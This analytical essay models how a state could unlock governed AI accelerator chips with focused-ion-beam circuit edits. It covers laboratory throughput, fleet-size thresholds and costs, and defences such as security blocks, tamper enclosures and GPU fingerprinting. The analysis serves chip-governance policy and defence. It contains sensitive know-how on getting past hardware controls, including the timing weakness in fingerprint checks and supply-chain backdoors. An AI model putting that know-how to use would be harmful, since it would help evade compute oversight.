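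Whether workshops could unlock governed AI chips depends largely on where the designer puts the lock. A lock that relies on a separate security chip beside the accelerator is exposed to technicians with repair-shop skills. If the whole mechanism is inside the accelerator's die, those technicians may be able to remove the accelerator from its board but still not unlock it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that locks need protection against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states. A tamper-responsive enclosure might also keep technicians away from the board.

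Repair-shop skills would still help with die-level work. A laboratory that edits accelerators may have to take them off their boards and put them back, and the middle estimate was that 90% survive reassembly and testing. The 99% claimed for graphics cards suggests this might be too pessimistic. Raising the estimate to 98% would increase overall yield from 65% to 71%. However, removing the processor puts the memory at less risk on a 4090 than on an H100, because the 4090's memory sits in separate packages on the board, while the H100's is in the same package as the processor.

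Buyers also seem willing to accept imperfect chips. A Hong Kong academic in the Gamers Nexus film bought a converted A100 with what appeared to be a faulty high-speed link to other GPUs. It was cheaper than a fully working one, and the fault made no difference when he used it alone. The fault would matter much more for training a large model, which requires constant communication between GPUs. But a state could use such chips for smaller jobs, so it might not have to discard every accelerator its technicians damaged.

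An attack on a well-protected chip doesn't always require working on the silicon with a FIB. In 2025, researchers published cheap physical attacks on server chips' protected-execution features, which are similar to Nvidia's Confidential Computing. These attacks take only minutes per machine. Such an attack on an accelerator might only let someone forge its reports, not unlock it.

Phones and consoles are better guides than graphics cards to how an attacker might get past a deliberate lock, but their manufacturers can keep improving the hardware. Police laboratories need new tools for new phones, and a modification chip for one console may not work on the next version. A state that already holds 10,000 identical accelerators has an easier problem. The manufacturer cannot change the silicon in chips it has already sold, so a single method that works on the hardware could remain useful for as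 long as the chips do.

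## At what fleet size does work on each chip become the limit?

An attacker can reuse a hardware method on every identical chip it holds, but the chips will go out of date within a few years. The laboratory's weekly output therefore matters more when the attacker wants more unlocked chips. At the worked example's rate of 83 chips a week, unlocking 500 would take six weeks and unlocking 100,000 would take about 23 years. The attacker would need about 23 such laboratories to unlock 100,000 within a year.

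Let *M* be the number of unlocked chips the attacker wants and *R* the number the laboratory unlocks each week once it has a working method. Finding the method takes *D* weeks, and the chips lose their value *T* weeks after the search begins.

The fleet size at which work on each chip becomes the limit depends on how the limit is defined. The work could take longer than finding the attack, it could take so long that the chips go out of date before the laboratory finishes, or it could cost more than getting the same compute elsewhere.

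### When unlocking takes longer than finding the attack

Unlocking *M* chips takes *M*/*R* weeks. This is longer than the identification phase when:

*M* > *R*·*D*

If identification takes a year (*D* = 52), the laboratory in the example reaches this point at about 4,300 chips. An attacker who wanted 1,000 chips would spend 52 weeks finding the attack and 12 weeks applying it, so even an infinitely fast laboratory would save only 12 weeks. An attacker who wanted 10,000 chips would spend 120 weeks applying the attack, and a second laboratory would cut that to 60.

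The crossover point rises if the lock is harder to analyse. If identification took two years, the crossover would be 8,600 chips, but the attacker would be no better off because it would start unlocking chips a year later.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory reaches full output on the day the method works. A state could hire technicians and buy FIBs during identification, but it would have to guess what equipment the method will need. If output climbed steadily from zero to 83 chips a week over the first year of exploitation, the laboratory's total would stay about 2,200 chips below the formula's for the rest of the attack.

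### When the chips go out of date first

After identification, *T* − *D* weeks remain. The attacker misses its goal when:

*M* > *R*(*T* − *D*)

If the chips lose their value after four years (*T* = 208), the laboratory has 156 weeks and can unlock about 12,900 chips. To unlock 100,000, it would have to average 641 a week, nearly eight times its output.

Faster identification helps less here than a bigger laboratory. Finding the attack in six months instead of a year would raise the limit from 12,900 to 15,100, while a second laboratory would double it. But if identification takes more than half of *T*, it takes longer than exploitation for any number of chips that the laboratory can unlock in time, so the lock protects mainly by being hard to analyse.

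Four years is a plausible but uncertain value for *T*. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. If the attack began on the day of that launch, the laboratory could unlock between 7,300 and 12,500 chips before they stopped being useful for frontier development. An attacker who got the chips before that launch would have more time.

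A state that cannot buy newer chips might also keep using old ones for longer. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, but Epoch AI's report *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that A100s still made up about a sixth of the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If *T* were six years, the limit would be 21,600 chips.

In practice the chips lose value gradually. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continued for four years, a fleet with 1% of the computing power sold in a quarter at the start would have only about 0.025% of the computing power sold in a quarter at the end.

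### How much compute the attacker loses

Even if the laboratory unlocks all 12,900 chips by the deadline, the last ones become available just as they become worthless. The average chip works for 78 of the 156 weeks between the method being ready and the deadline, so the laboratory gets about half the compute it would have had if every chip had started at once. If the value of a week's work also halves every nine months, the laboratory gets only about 29% of the value. The loss is smaller for a smaller fleet: the laboratory would finish unlocking 4,300 chips in week 104 and get 83% of the compute they would have provided if all had started at once.

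The laboratory also destroys part of the fleet. At the example's yield of 63%, the state would need 20,500 locked chips to get 12,900 working ones. Without a lock, those 20,500 chips would have provided more than four times as much compute over the four years.

If a state had fewer than 20,500 locked chips, its laboratory would get through all of them before time ran out. The laboratory starts work on 131 chips a week, so a fleet of 10,000 would take it 76 weeks.

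Chips that fail in service reduce the total further. If 1% of the unlocked chips failed each week, about 6,600 would be working at the end of the four years, instead of 12,900.

### When other compute is cheaper

A state might be able to buy smuggled chips that have no lock, rent chips abroad, or make its own. Suppose identification costs *I*, each unlocked chip costs a further *c*, and an equivalent chip from another source costs *P*. Unlocking saves money when:

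*M* > *I*/(*P* − *c*)

This sets a minimum fleet size. If *c* is higher than *P*, unlocking never saves money.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, or $45,000 to $60,000 for a $30,000 chip. If a state had to buy locked chips at $30,000 each, each unlocked chip would cost about $49,200, including the purchase, on the figures in the worked example. Buying smuggled chips would be cheaper at $45,000 each. At $60,000, unlocking would save $10,800 per chip, and the state would recover the cost of a $50 million identification phase after about 4,600 chips.

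A state that already holds locked chips and has no other use for them pays only for the laboratory work, about $1,600 per unlocked chip. It would therefore recover the cost of the same identification phase after unlocking roughly 900 to 1,200 chips.

Smuggling is an alternative to unlocking chips only while chips without locks are available. If every new accelerator had a lock, smugglers would deliver locked chips, and the state would have to pay for both the smuggling and the laboratory.

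Renting is usually legal. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centres, subject to restrictions on who the customer is and what the work is for. Renting also makes it pointless to unlock chips late. If an equivalent chip rents for *p* a week, an unlocked chip has to work for *c*/*p* weeks before it has saved its own cost. The largest number worth unlocking is therefore:

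*R*(*T* − *D* − *c*/*p*)

The table assumes a rent of $500 a week, or about $3 an hour, and leaves out the cost of identification.

| What the state pays for locked chips | Cost per unlocked chip | Weeks to earn it back | Chips worth unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it has no other use for them | $1,600 | 3 | 12,700 |
| $30,000 for each chip it ruins | $19,200 | 38 | 9,800 |
| $30,000 for every chip | $49,200 | 98 | 4,800 |
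| $45,000 for every chip | $73,000 | 146 | 800 |
| $60,000 for every chip | $96,800 | 194 | None |

For a state that pays $30,000 for every chip, unlocking 4,800 would save about $70 million in rent overall, so identification would have to cost less than that. The real savings would probably be smaller, because rents tend to fall as chips age and the owner of an unlocked chip pays for electricity. But a state might not want to do military work in a foreign data centre, and the United States could tighten the rules on renting at any time.

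Domestic chips are harder to price. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost. A domestic chip that did half the work of a governed one would be the better buy only if it cost less than half as much as an unlocked chip.

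Each of these sources is limited, so a state that badly wants compute may use all of them. It would then compare the cost of unlocking a chip with the price of the most expensive one it could still get elsewhere, which could be well above the usual price.

### How large are real fleets?

The two best-known public figures for the number of chips used in a training run, 2,048 for DeepSeek's V3 and 16,000 for Meta's Llama 3, are now out of date. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive says there are already plans to bring 400,000 online next (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026).

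Some developers still train on much smaller clusters. Lockwood reports that Microsoft's recent MAI-Base-1 model was trained on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, and on only 4,096 in the last stage.

Figures for whole sites are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and Stargate's Texas site at 1.019 million. A laboratory would have to work on physical chips, and there are fewer of those. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said in September that Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs working, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives a company-wide total of nearly 1.44 million GPUs once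 this year's additions are running.

An attacker gains more H100-equivalents per chip by unlocking newer hardware. Based on Epoch's smuggling figures, one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. If both chips took the same time to unlock, a laboratory would gain about 2.5 times as much compute each week from B200s as from H100s.

Smuggling gives the best indication of how many chips a state could acquire despite export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that 466,000 chips had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. These are equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or about a third of China's AI compute. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025,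 and compares it to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

These numbers are very uncertain. Indictments and press investigations cover only about 157,000 chips, and Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling they represent. It allowed for a share from 10% to 80% and combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. Its 90% range runs from 211,000 chips to almost 1.1 million.

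Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a similar total of 378,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation because they started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting sales. Trade records are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the largest smuggling case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. Since this is only one route, a total of several hundred thousand is believable.

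The table shows how many weeks a laboratory would need to unlock as many chips as each of these fleets contains. Bold figures fit within the 156 weeks that remain after a year of identification.

| Fleet | Chips | 10 a week | 100 a week | 1,000 a week | 10,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 training run | 2,048 | 205 | **20** | **2** | **0.2** |
| MAI-Base-1 training run | 8,192 | 819 | **82** | **8** | **0.8** |
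| Llama 3 training run | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 | **16** | **1.6** |
| GPT-6 Astra training run | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | **100** | **10** |
| Smuggled into China, 2024–25 | 450,000 | 45,000 | 4,500 | 450 | **45** |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 550,000 | 55,000 | 5,500 | 550 | **55** |
| All of SpaceXAI, end of 2026 | 1,440,000 | 144,000 | 14,400 | 1,440 | **144** |

A laboratory unlocking 10 chips a week couldn't assemble even DeepSeek's cluster in time. At 100 a week, it could assemble that cluster in five months but would narrowly miss the deadline for Meta's. The four-year build-up described earlier would raise the rate to about 1,150 a week, enough to match the Astra run in 87 weeks. But the build-up would take the whole of *T*, so the state would have to start it well before it had the chips.

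### A small covert project

A secret project that breaks a treaty might need very few chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. According to the commentary in *Article V* (If Anyone Builds It), the limit of 16 fits these thresholds.

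An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, sixteen H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in about two years. With 130 unlocked H100s, a secret project could reach the ban threshold in three months.

After spending a year finding the attack, the laboratory in the example could unlock 130 chips in less than two weeks. It would stay below 130 chips over the remaining 156 weeks only if the work on each chip were slow enough to hold output below one chip a week. A lock that needed thousands of separate edits might slow the work that much.

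For most locks, the slow work on each chip provides almost no protection against a project of this size. The state would still have to find a way past the lock and move the chips out of a monitored facility without anyone noticing.

### Ten thousand chips

Other proposals concern larger fleets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of chips for multiple months. Petrie's security goal for the embedded off-switch is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

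In the example, 10,000 chips is more than twice the crossover point of 4,300 but below the deadline limit of 12,900. The laboratory would unlock the last chip in week 172, with 36 weeks left before the deadline, so a lock that allowed 83 chips a week would not meet Petrie's goal. To meet it, the lock would have to keep the attacker's total output below 64 chips a week, or below 77 if the attacker needed all 10,000 together for a six-month training run. A state could respond to either limit by opening a second laboratory.

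A fleet of 10,000 H100s is now small for frontier training, though preventing its use would not stop every dangerous project. If each chip in the Astra run counts as 2.5 H100s, the fleet would have about 4% of that cluster's computing power.

### A frontier training run

An attacker who wants to match the leading developers has a harder problem, because the number of chips it needs keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 2.3% growth a week. A laboratory with constant output adds the same number of chips each week, so its stock grows at a declining percentage rate. After 44 weeks of exploitation, that rate drops below 2.3% a week, and the attacker then falls further behind the leading site.

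The size of the laboratory doesn't affect when the state's computing power peaks as a share of the leading site's. A state with ten laboratories would have ten times as many chips, but its share would peak in the same week. To keep up, it would have to double its stock of unlocked chips every seven months. Otherwise, the laboratory could help it reach the frontier only briefly.

By contrast, an attacker with a fixed goal, such as training a model as capable as today's best, would need fewer chips each year. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computing. A slow laboratory might therefore eventually unlock enough chips.

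### A national fleet

A state might also want a large stock of governed chips for everything from research to running AI services. These uses don't require all the chips to work together, so each chip becomes useful as soon as it leaves the laboratory. But they involve many more chips. OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

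A state with 450,000 locked chips would need about 22 laboratories like the one in the example to process them all in 156 weeks. The laboratories would unlock about 284,000 chips and destroy the other 166,000, worth about $5 billion at $30,000 each. The state would probably stop early, because a chip unlocked in the last few weeks would hardly be worth the work.

New chips could also arrive faster than the laboratories could unlock them. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or about 5,400 a week. If those chips had been locked, they would have arrived 41 times as fast as the laboratory in the example could start work on them.

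## What would raise or lower the rate?

A state with more locked chips than its laboratory can handle would try to unlock them faster. It could open more laboratories, prepare chips in batches, automate its instruments, or count on its staff getting faster with practice. The lock's designers can lower the rate by making each chip take longer to unlock, making more chips break, or reducing the number of chips that one success unlocks.

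### Which improvements increase output?

The three Chinese scenarios have different bottlenecks, so an improvement that helps one may not help another. The number of technicians limits the existing laboratory, the number of operators limits the national programme, and the number of FIBs limits the four-year build-up. The table gives the number of chips unlocked per week, starting from the middle estimates of eight hours' preparation, a three-hour edit and a 65% yield.

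| Change | Existing laboratory | National programme | Four-year build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 210 | 1,150 |
| Preparation takes 4 hours instead of 8 | 34 | 210 | 1,150 |
| Operators attend only half of each edit | 28 | 280 | 1,150 |
| The edit takes 1.5 hours instead of 3 | 28 | 280 | 1,280 |
| Preparation and edit both take half as long | 57 | 420 | 2,300 |
| 90% survive the edit instead of 80% | 32 | 240 | 1,300 |

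Breaking fewer chips is the only single improvement that helps all three, but its benefit is limited. At a yield of 65%, breaking none would raise output by at most 54%. Working faster has no such limit, provided that the state speeds up every stage.

A second laboratory doubles output if the state can equip and staff it, but splitting the same ten FIBs between two buildings barely increases it. Separate teams could still try different approaches during the identification phase and perhaps find a method sooner.

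### Batches, automation and AI

Happel's estimate of a day's preparation assumed that technicians prepare one chip at a time. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Failure Analysis Takes Days…It Should Take Hours* calls manual sample preparation a serious bottleneck in failure-analysis laboratories that can delay results by days or weeks, although the company sells the machines that would replace manual work. A technician who could load several accelerators into a machine and leave it running would need far fewer hours per chip, but a badly adjusted machine would ruin several chips at once.

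Faster methods can also damage more chips. The trade journal EDFA Magazine (2026) reports that participants at a late 2025 meeting of FIB users agreed that certain lasers can speed up the removal of material, but worried about heat damage and cost. If a faster method halved preparation time in the existing laboratory but cut survival at that stage from 90% to 80%, the laboratory would unlock about five more chips a week and ruin about nine more. A state with plenty of locked chips might accept that trade-off.

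Automation of the FIB itself has started with easier jobs. An article in EDFA Magazine (2026) reports that operators used to say no computer could take over their work, but that this view has changed. Operators can now use design files to navigate to the right place on a whole wafer or a single chip. However, the article is about slicing and imaging faulty chips, which don't need to work afterwards. *Automated Full Wafer FIB Marking* (2025) covers another simple job, marking selected chips on a wafer. Marking by hand is inefficient at high volume, and people miscount or mark the wrong chip.

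Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much time automation saves on a circuit edit. A state's job would suit automation unusually well because it is repetitive. The largest benefit might be that one operator could look after several machines, which would help the national programme but not the four-year build-up.

AI could also help, but the main proposal for using it in circuit editing would save only planning time. Steve Herschbein, who led a discussion reported in EDFA Magazine (2025), suggested a tool that would simulate possible edits and choose the least disruptive. A state plans its edit once, so the tool would shorten identification but hardly affect weekly output. AI that recognised when to stop the beam would be more useful, because that step depends most on the operator's experience. It might also let the national programme use people with less training.

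*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that electron microscopes and FIBs are getting cheaper, but also that chips have smaller features and more layers of wiring than before. Lower prices would matter more to a private project than to a state, which is short of suitable machines rather than money.

### How much does practice help?

No learning curve for circuit editing appears to be public. In the best-known curve for skilled manual work, which the engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936, the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Assembling an aircraft is very different from preparing a chip, so the 20% figure is only a rough guide.

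If technicians took eight hours to unlock the hundredth chip and improved at Wright's rate, they would need less than two hours for the ten-thousandth. If they improved by only 10% each time the total number of chips unlocked doubled, they would need about four hours.

FIB time should fall more slowly, because practice doesn't make the beam cut faster. Suppose the beam runs for 1.5 hours of a three-hour edit, and only the other 1.5 hours shrink at Wright's rate. By the ten-thousandth chip, the edit would still take about 1.8 hours. The FIBs in the four-year build-up could then edit at most about 1,900 chips a week, up from 1,150.

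Parallel laboratories would lose some of this benefit if they did not share their methods. At Wright's rate, if ten laboratories each unlocked 1,000 chips, the last chip at each would take about twice as much labour as the last chip at one laboratory that unlocked all 10,000. Sharing what they learned would avoid most of that loss but make a programme harder to hide.

### Ten thousand small locks

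Petrie's embedded off-switch could slow the laboratory down far more than these improvements would speed it up, because each chip would need more edits. The off-switch has about 10,000 security blocks. Each is a small circuit that allows a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while the block is authorised.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a new random number for each licence and sends it to the authoriser, normally through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so old licences cannot be reused. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. In the main design the blocks store only the authoriser's public key, so a laboratory gains nothing by reading that key.

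Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip with as many transistors as the H100. The paper says in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block and in another that it would have to disable the majority. Disabling the majority would take about 5,000 edits, each made without damaging the operation that the block controls.

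Petrie gives no time or success rate for an edit. At one hour each, which is faster than the middle estimate, 5,000 edits would take about 42 weeks on one FIB running 120 hours a week. The 40 FIBs in the four-year build-up would finish about one chip a week. If each edit independently had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip working, only 0.7% of chips would survive, and the 40 FIBs would produce a working one roughly every three years. For half of the chips to survive, no more than about one edit in 7,200 could fail.

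Editing time alone would limit those 40 FIBs to about 50 chips a year, even if no edit ever failed. To unlock 10,000 chips in the 156 weeks that remain after a year of identification, they would have to make each edit in 54 seconds.

These estimates depend on a design that has not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates hardware off-switches as plausible but without working prototypes. It also doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers added protection against leaked signals and deliberately induced errors. If each block had to be ten times larger, only 1,000 blocks would fit in 0.5% of the chip. An attacker would then need about 500 edits, 61% of chips would survive them, and 40 FIBs could unlock about six chips a week. Keeping all 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip, which chipmakers might resist.

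Owners would have other reasons to object. A fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The blocks also have to send data out of the chip, which would worry anyone running an isolated data centre. Because a restart resets every allowance, a power cut at a site with 10,000 chips could require 100 million new licences.

### Do the blocks fail independently?

The 0.7% survival rate assumes that fatal mistakes are independent. If they clustered as strongly as the faults on Hewlett-Packard's circuit boards, 35% of chips would survive 5,000 edits. Even then, the FIBs would finish only about 50 chips a year, of which about 18 would work. A designer can therefore argue more strongly from the time the edits take than from the number of chips they ruin.

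Assuming that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time is more dangerous, because ten thousand copies of the same circuit contain the same mistakes. A flaw in the logic, the random numbers or the signature scheme could open all of them at once, however many there are, and so could theft of the authoriser's private key.

Petrie recognises this and suggests mixing several designs in each chip. Some blocks would work without random numbers, some without public-key cryptography, and some without any cryptography. Chips from different batches could also use different keys. Some of these alternatives store secrets in the chip, which would make key extraction worthwhile again, but the secrets would differ from block to block.

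Mixing block designs slows the attacker more if it must defeat every block than if it must defeat only half. Suppose a chip has four designs with 2,500 blocks each, and the attacker finds a flaw that opens every block of one design. If it needs half of the blocks, it has 2,500 edits left to make, which would take one FIB about 21 weeks. A similar flaw in a second design would remove the need for edits. If the attacker needs every block, those two flaws would still leave it with 5,000 edits.

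### Turning failures into lost chips

A tamper response mainly lowers the yield. Responses range from erasing a key the chip needs to boot to cracking the silicon. If the laboratory got past the response on half of its chips, and every other loss were at its middle value, the overall yield would fall from 65% to 32% and the cost per unlocked chip would rise from about $20,000 to about $66,000. A fleet of 10,000 would provide about 3,200 working chips instead of 6,500.

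Tamper response might hardly change weekly output, however, because it would destroy chips at the start of the line, before they had used much of the technicians' or operators' time. If the national programme had enough people to open the enclosures, it could start on about 650 chips a week instead of 324 and still unlock 210. Tamper response is therefore a much better defence against a state with few chips than against one with a large supply.

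The state would also practise until it succeeded more than half the time. Each failure would use up a sample, but 500 failures at $30,000 each would come to only $15 million. If nobody found a reliable way past the response, the laboratory would stay in the identification phase and its weekly capacity would be irrelevant.

False alarms are the main drawback for honest owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a low rate could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip averaged one false alarm a century and the response were permanent, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million. The interruptions would hardly matter, because they would add about three a day to the more than 50 that a cluster of that size would already have at the rate Meta experienced.

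Over four years, false alarms would destroy about 4% of the fleet. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. The sensors also need a battery to keep working when the chip has no external power, including during shipping.

### How many chips should one enclosure hold?

The size of an enclosure determines how many chips an attacker can reach by opening it. Suppose opening one takes 40 hours of skilled work. If every accelerator has its own enclosure, this adds 40 hours per chip, five times the middle estimate for preparation. If one enclosure surrounds a rack of 72, it adds 33 minutes per chip. If the enclosure is the only protection, the attacker can then use all 72 without any work on the silicon.

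A large enclosure with a tamper response gives the defender one advantage, because a failed break would destroy 72 chips, worth about $2.2 million. Fifty failures during identification would destroy 3,600 chips, compared with 50 if each chip had its own enclosure. The attacker could reduce this loss by practising on racks in which most of the accelerators had already worn out.

Large enclosures are harder for owners to maintain, because opening one for repairs weakens the protection. At the failure rates that China's repair trade reports, between 14 and 36 of the accelerators in a sealed rack would need attention each year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. They expect this to be easier in Nvidia's racks, where accelerators communicate through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the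 routes between others. But eight spares for every 64 working accelerators would raise the cost of accelerators by 12.5%.

An enclosure must also let heat out. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be extremely thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both the chip and the cooler has to let air or liquid through without giving an intruder a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. This avoids openings for coolant but adds equipment that nobody can reach if it fails.

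### Harder chips and more designs

Power wiring on the back of the chip would stop technicians from thinning it there, so each chip would take longer to prepare and fewer would probably survive. No figures for this appear to be public. If preparation took 24 hours per chip and 70% survived, which are the pessimistic values, the national programme's output would fall from 210 chips a week to just over 70. The four-year build-up would fall from 1,150 to about 330.

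Defenders would get this protection without extra effort, since manufacturers are adopting back-side power for its performance. The protection may not last, because manufacturers must still be able to find faults in their chips. EDFA Magazine (2025) describes analysis techniques that specialists had "reinvented" for back-side power, and Thermo Fisher says such chips require new processes for failure analysis. A state could eventually buy or copy the resulting tools.

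Designers could also make each chip take longer to unlock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests embedding components in materials that are difficult to work with, to make industrial-scale tampering more expensive. It also suggests component pairing, in which parts do not work with unrecognised replacements. Pairing could lower an attacker's yield, because a laboratory that damaged a memory stack could not simply fit another, but it would also complicate ordinary repairs.

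If a fleet used several chip designs, each unlocking method would work on fewer chips. With four designs that each took a year to break, one team would need four years, by which time many of the chips would be out of date. A state could use four teams at once, so it would mainly need more experts and sample chips rather than more time. New generations of chips have a similar effect if each one fixes the weaknesses of the last. But the chipmaker has to design and test every version, and its customers have to make the different versions work together.

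Changes to the silicon take years to reach the chips in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, says buyers have to request tamper protection while a chip is still being designed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected chips would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker starts work on built-in protection.

### Making a stolen key less useful

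Hardware fingerprints would reduce what an attacker gains from each key it extracts. An attacker with a copy of the key used in location checks could move the chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a key.

Before the sale, the manufacturer would run a test program on each chip with many different starting numbers and record the results. Later, a trusted server would send the chip one of those numbers that it hadn't already used for that chip. The chip would run the program, and the server would check the result and the time it took. In the prototype, different parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip.

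Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs. They have not tested whether the fingerprints stay distinct across thousands of chips, or stay stable as the chips age, move or change temperature.

Timing could be a greater weakness. Each run of the test program takes about 2.9 seconds. Making it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel to a point 4,300 kilometres away and back. An attacker could then move the chip a long way without its response arriving late. An attacker might also learn to simulate the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many test programs and keeping some in reserve.

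If fingerprints proved reliable, a laboratory that destroyed a chip to get its key could no longer pretend that the chip was still in its rack. The cost to owners would be small, because the method needs only software. But fingerprints would not slow a state that edited out the lock and ignored the location checks, because a fingerprint does not stop a chip from computing.

### Attacks that avoid the laboratory

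Slowing the laboratory down would give a state more reason to look for an attack that needs no work on each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacturing would be in every chip of a production run. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. That might catch an added circuit, but imaging would not reveal a subtle mistake in the approved design, because the chips would match the design.

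A state can run a laboratory while other experts search for a flaw that would unlock the whole fleet. If, as an illustration, the search had a 20% chance of success each year, it would have a 59% chance of succeeding within four years. The laboratory's rate would matter in the other 41% of cases, and in the rest until the search succeeded.

Doubling the number of security blocks would leave the 59% unchanged, so designers have to close the easier routes first. If better checking of the design, firmware and signing keys halved the yearly chance from 20% to 10%, the 59% would fall to 34%.
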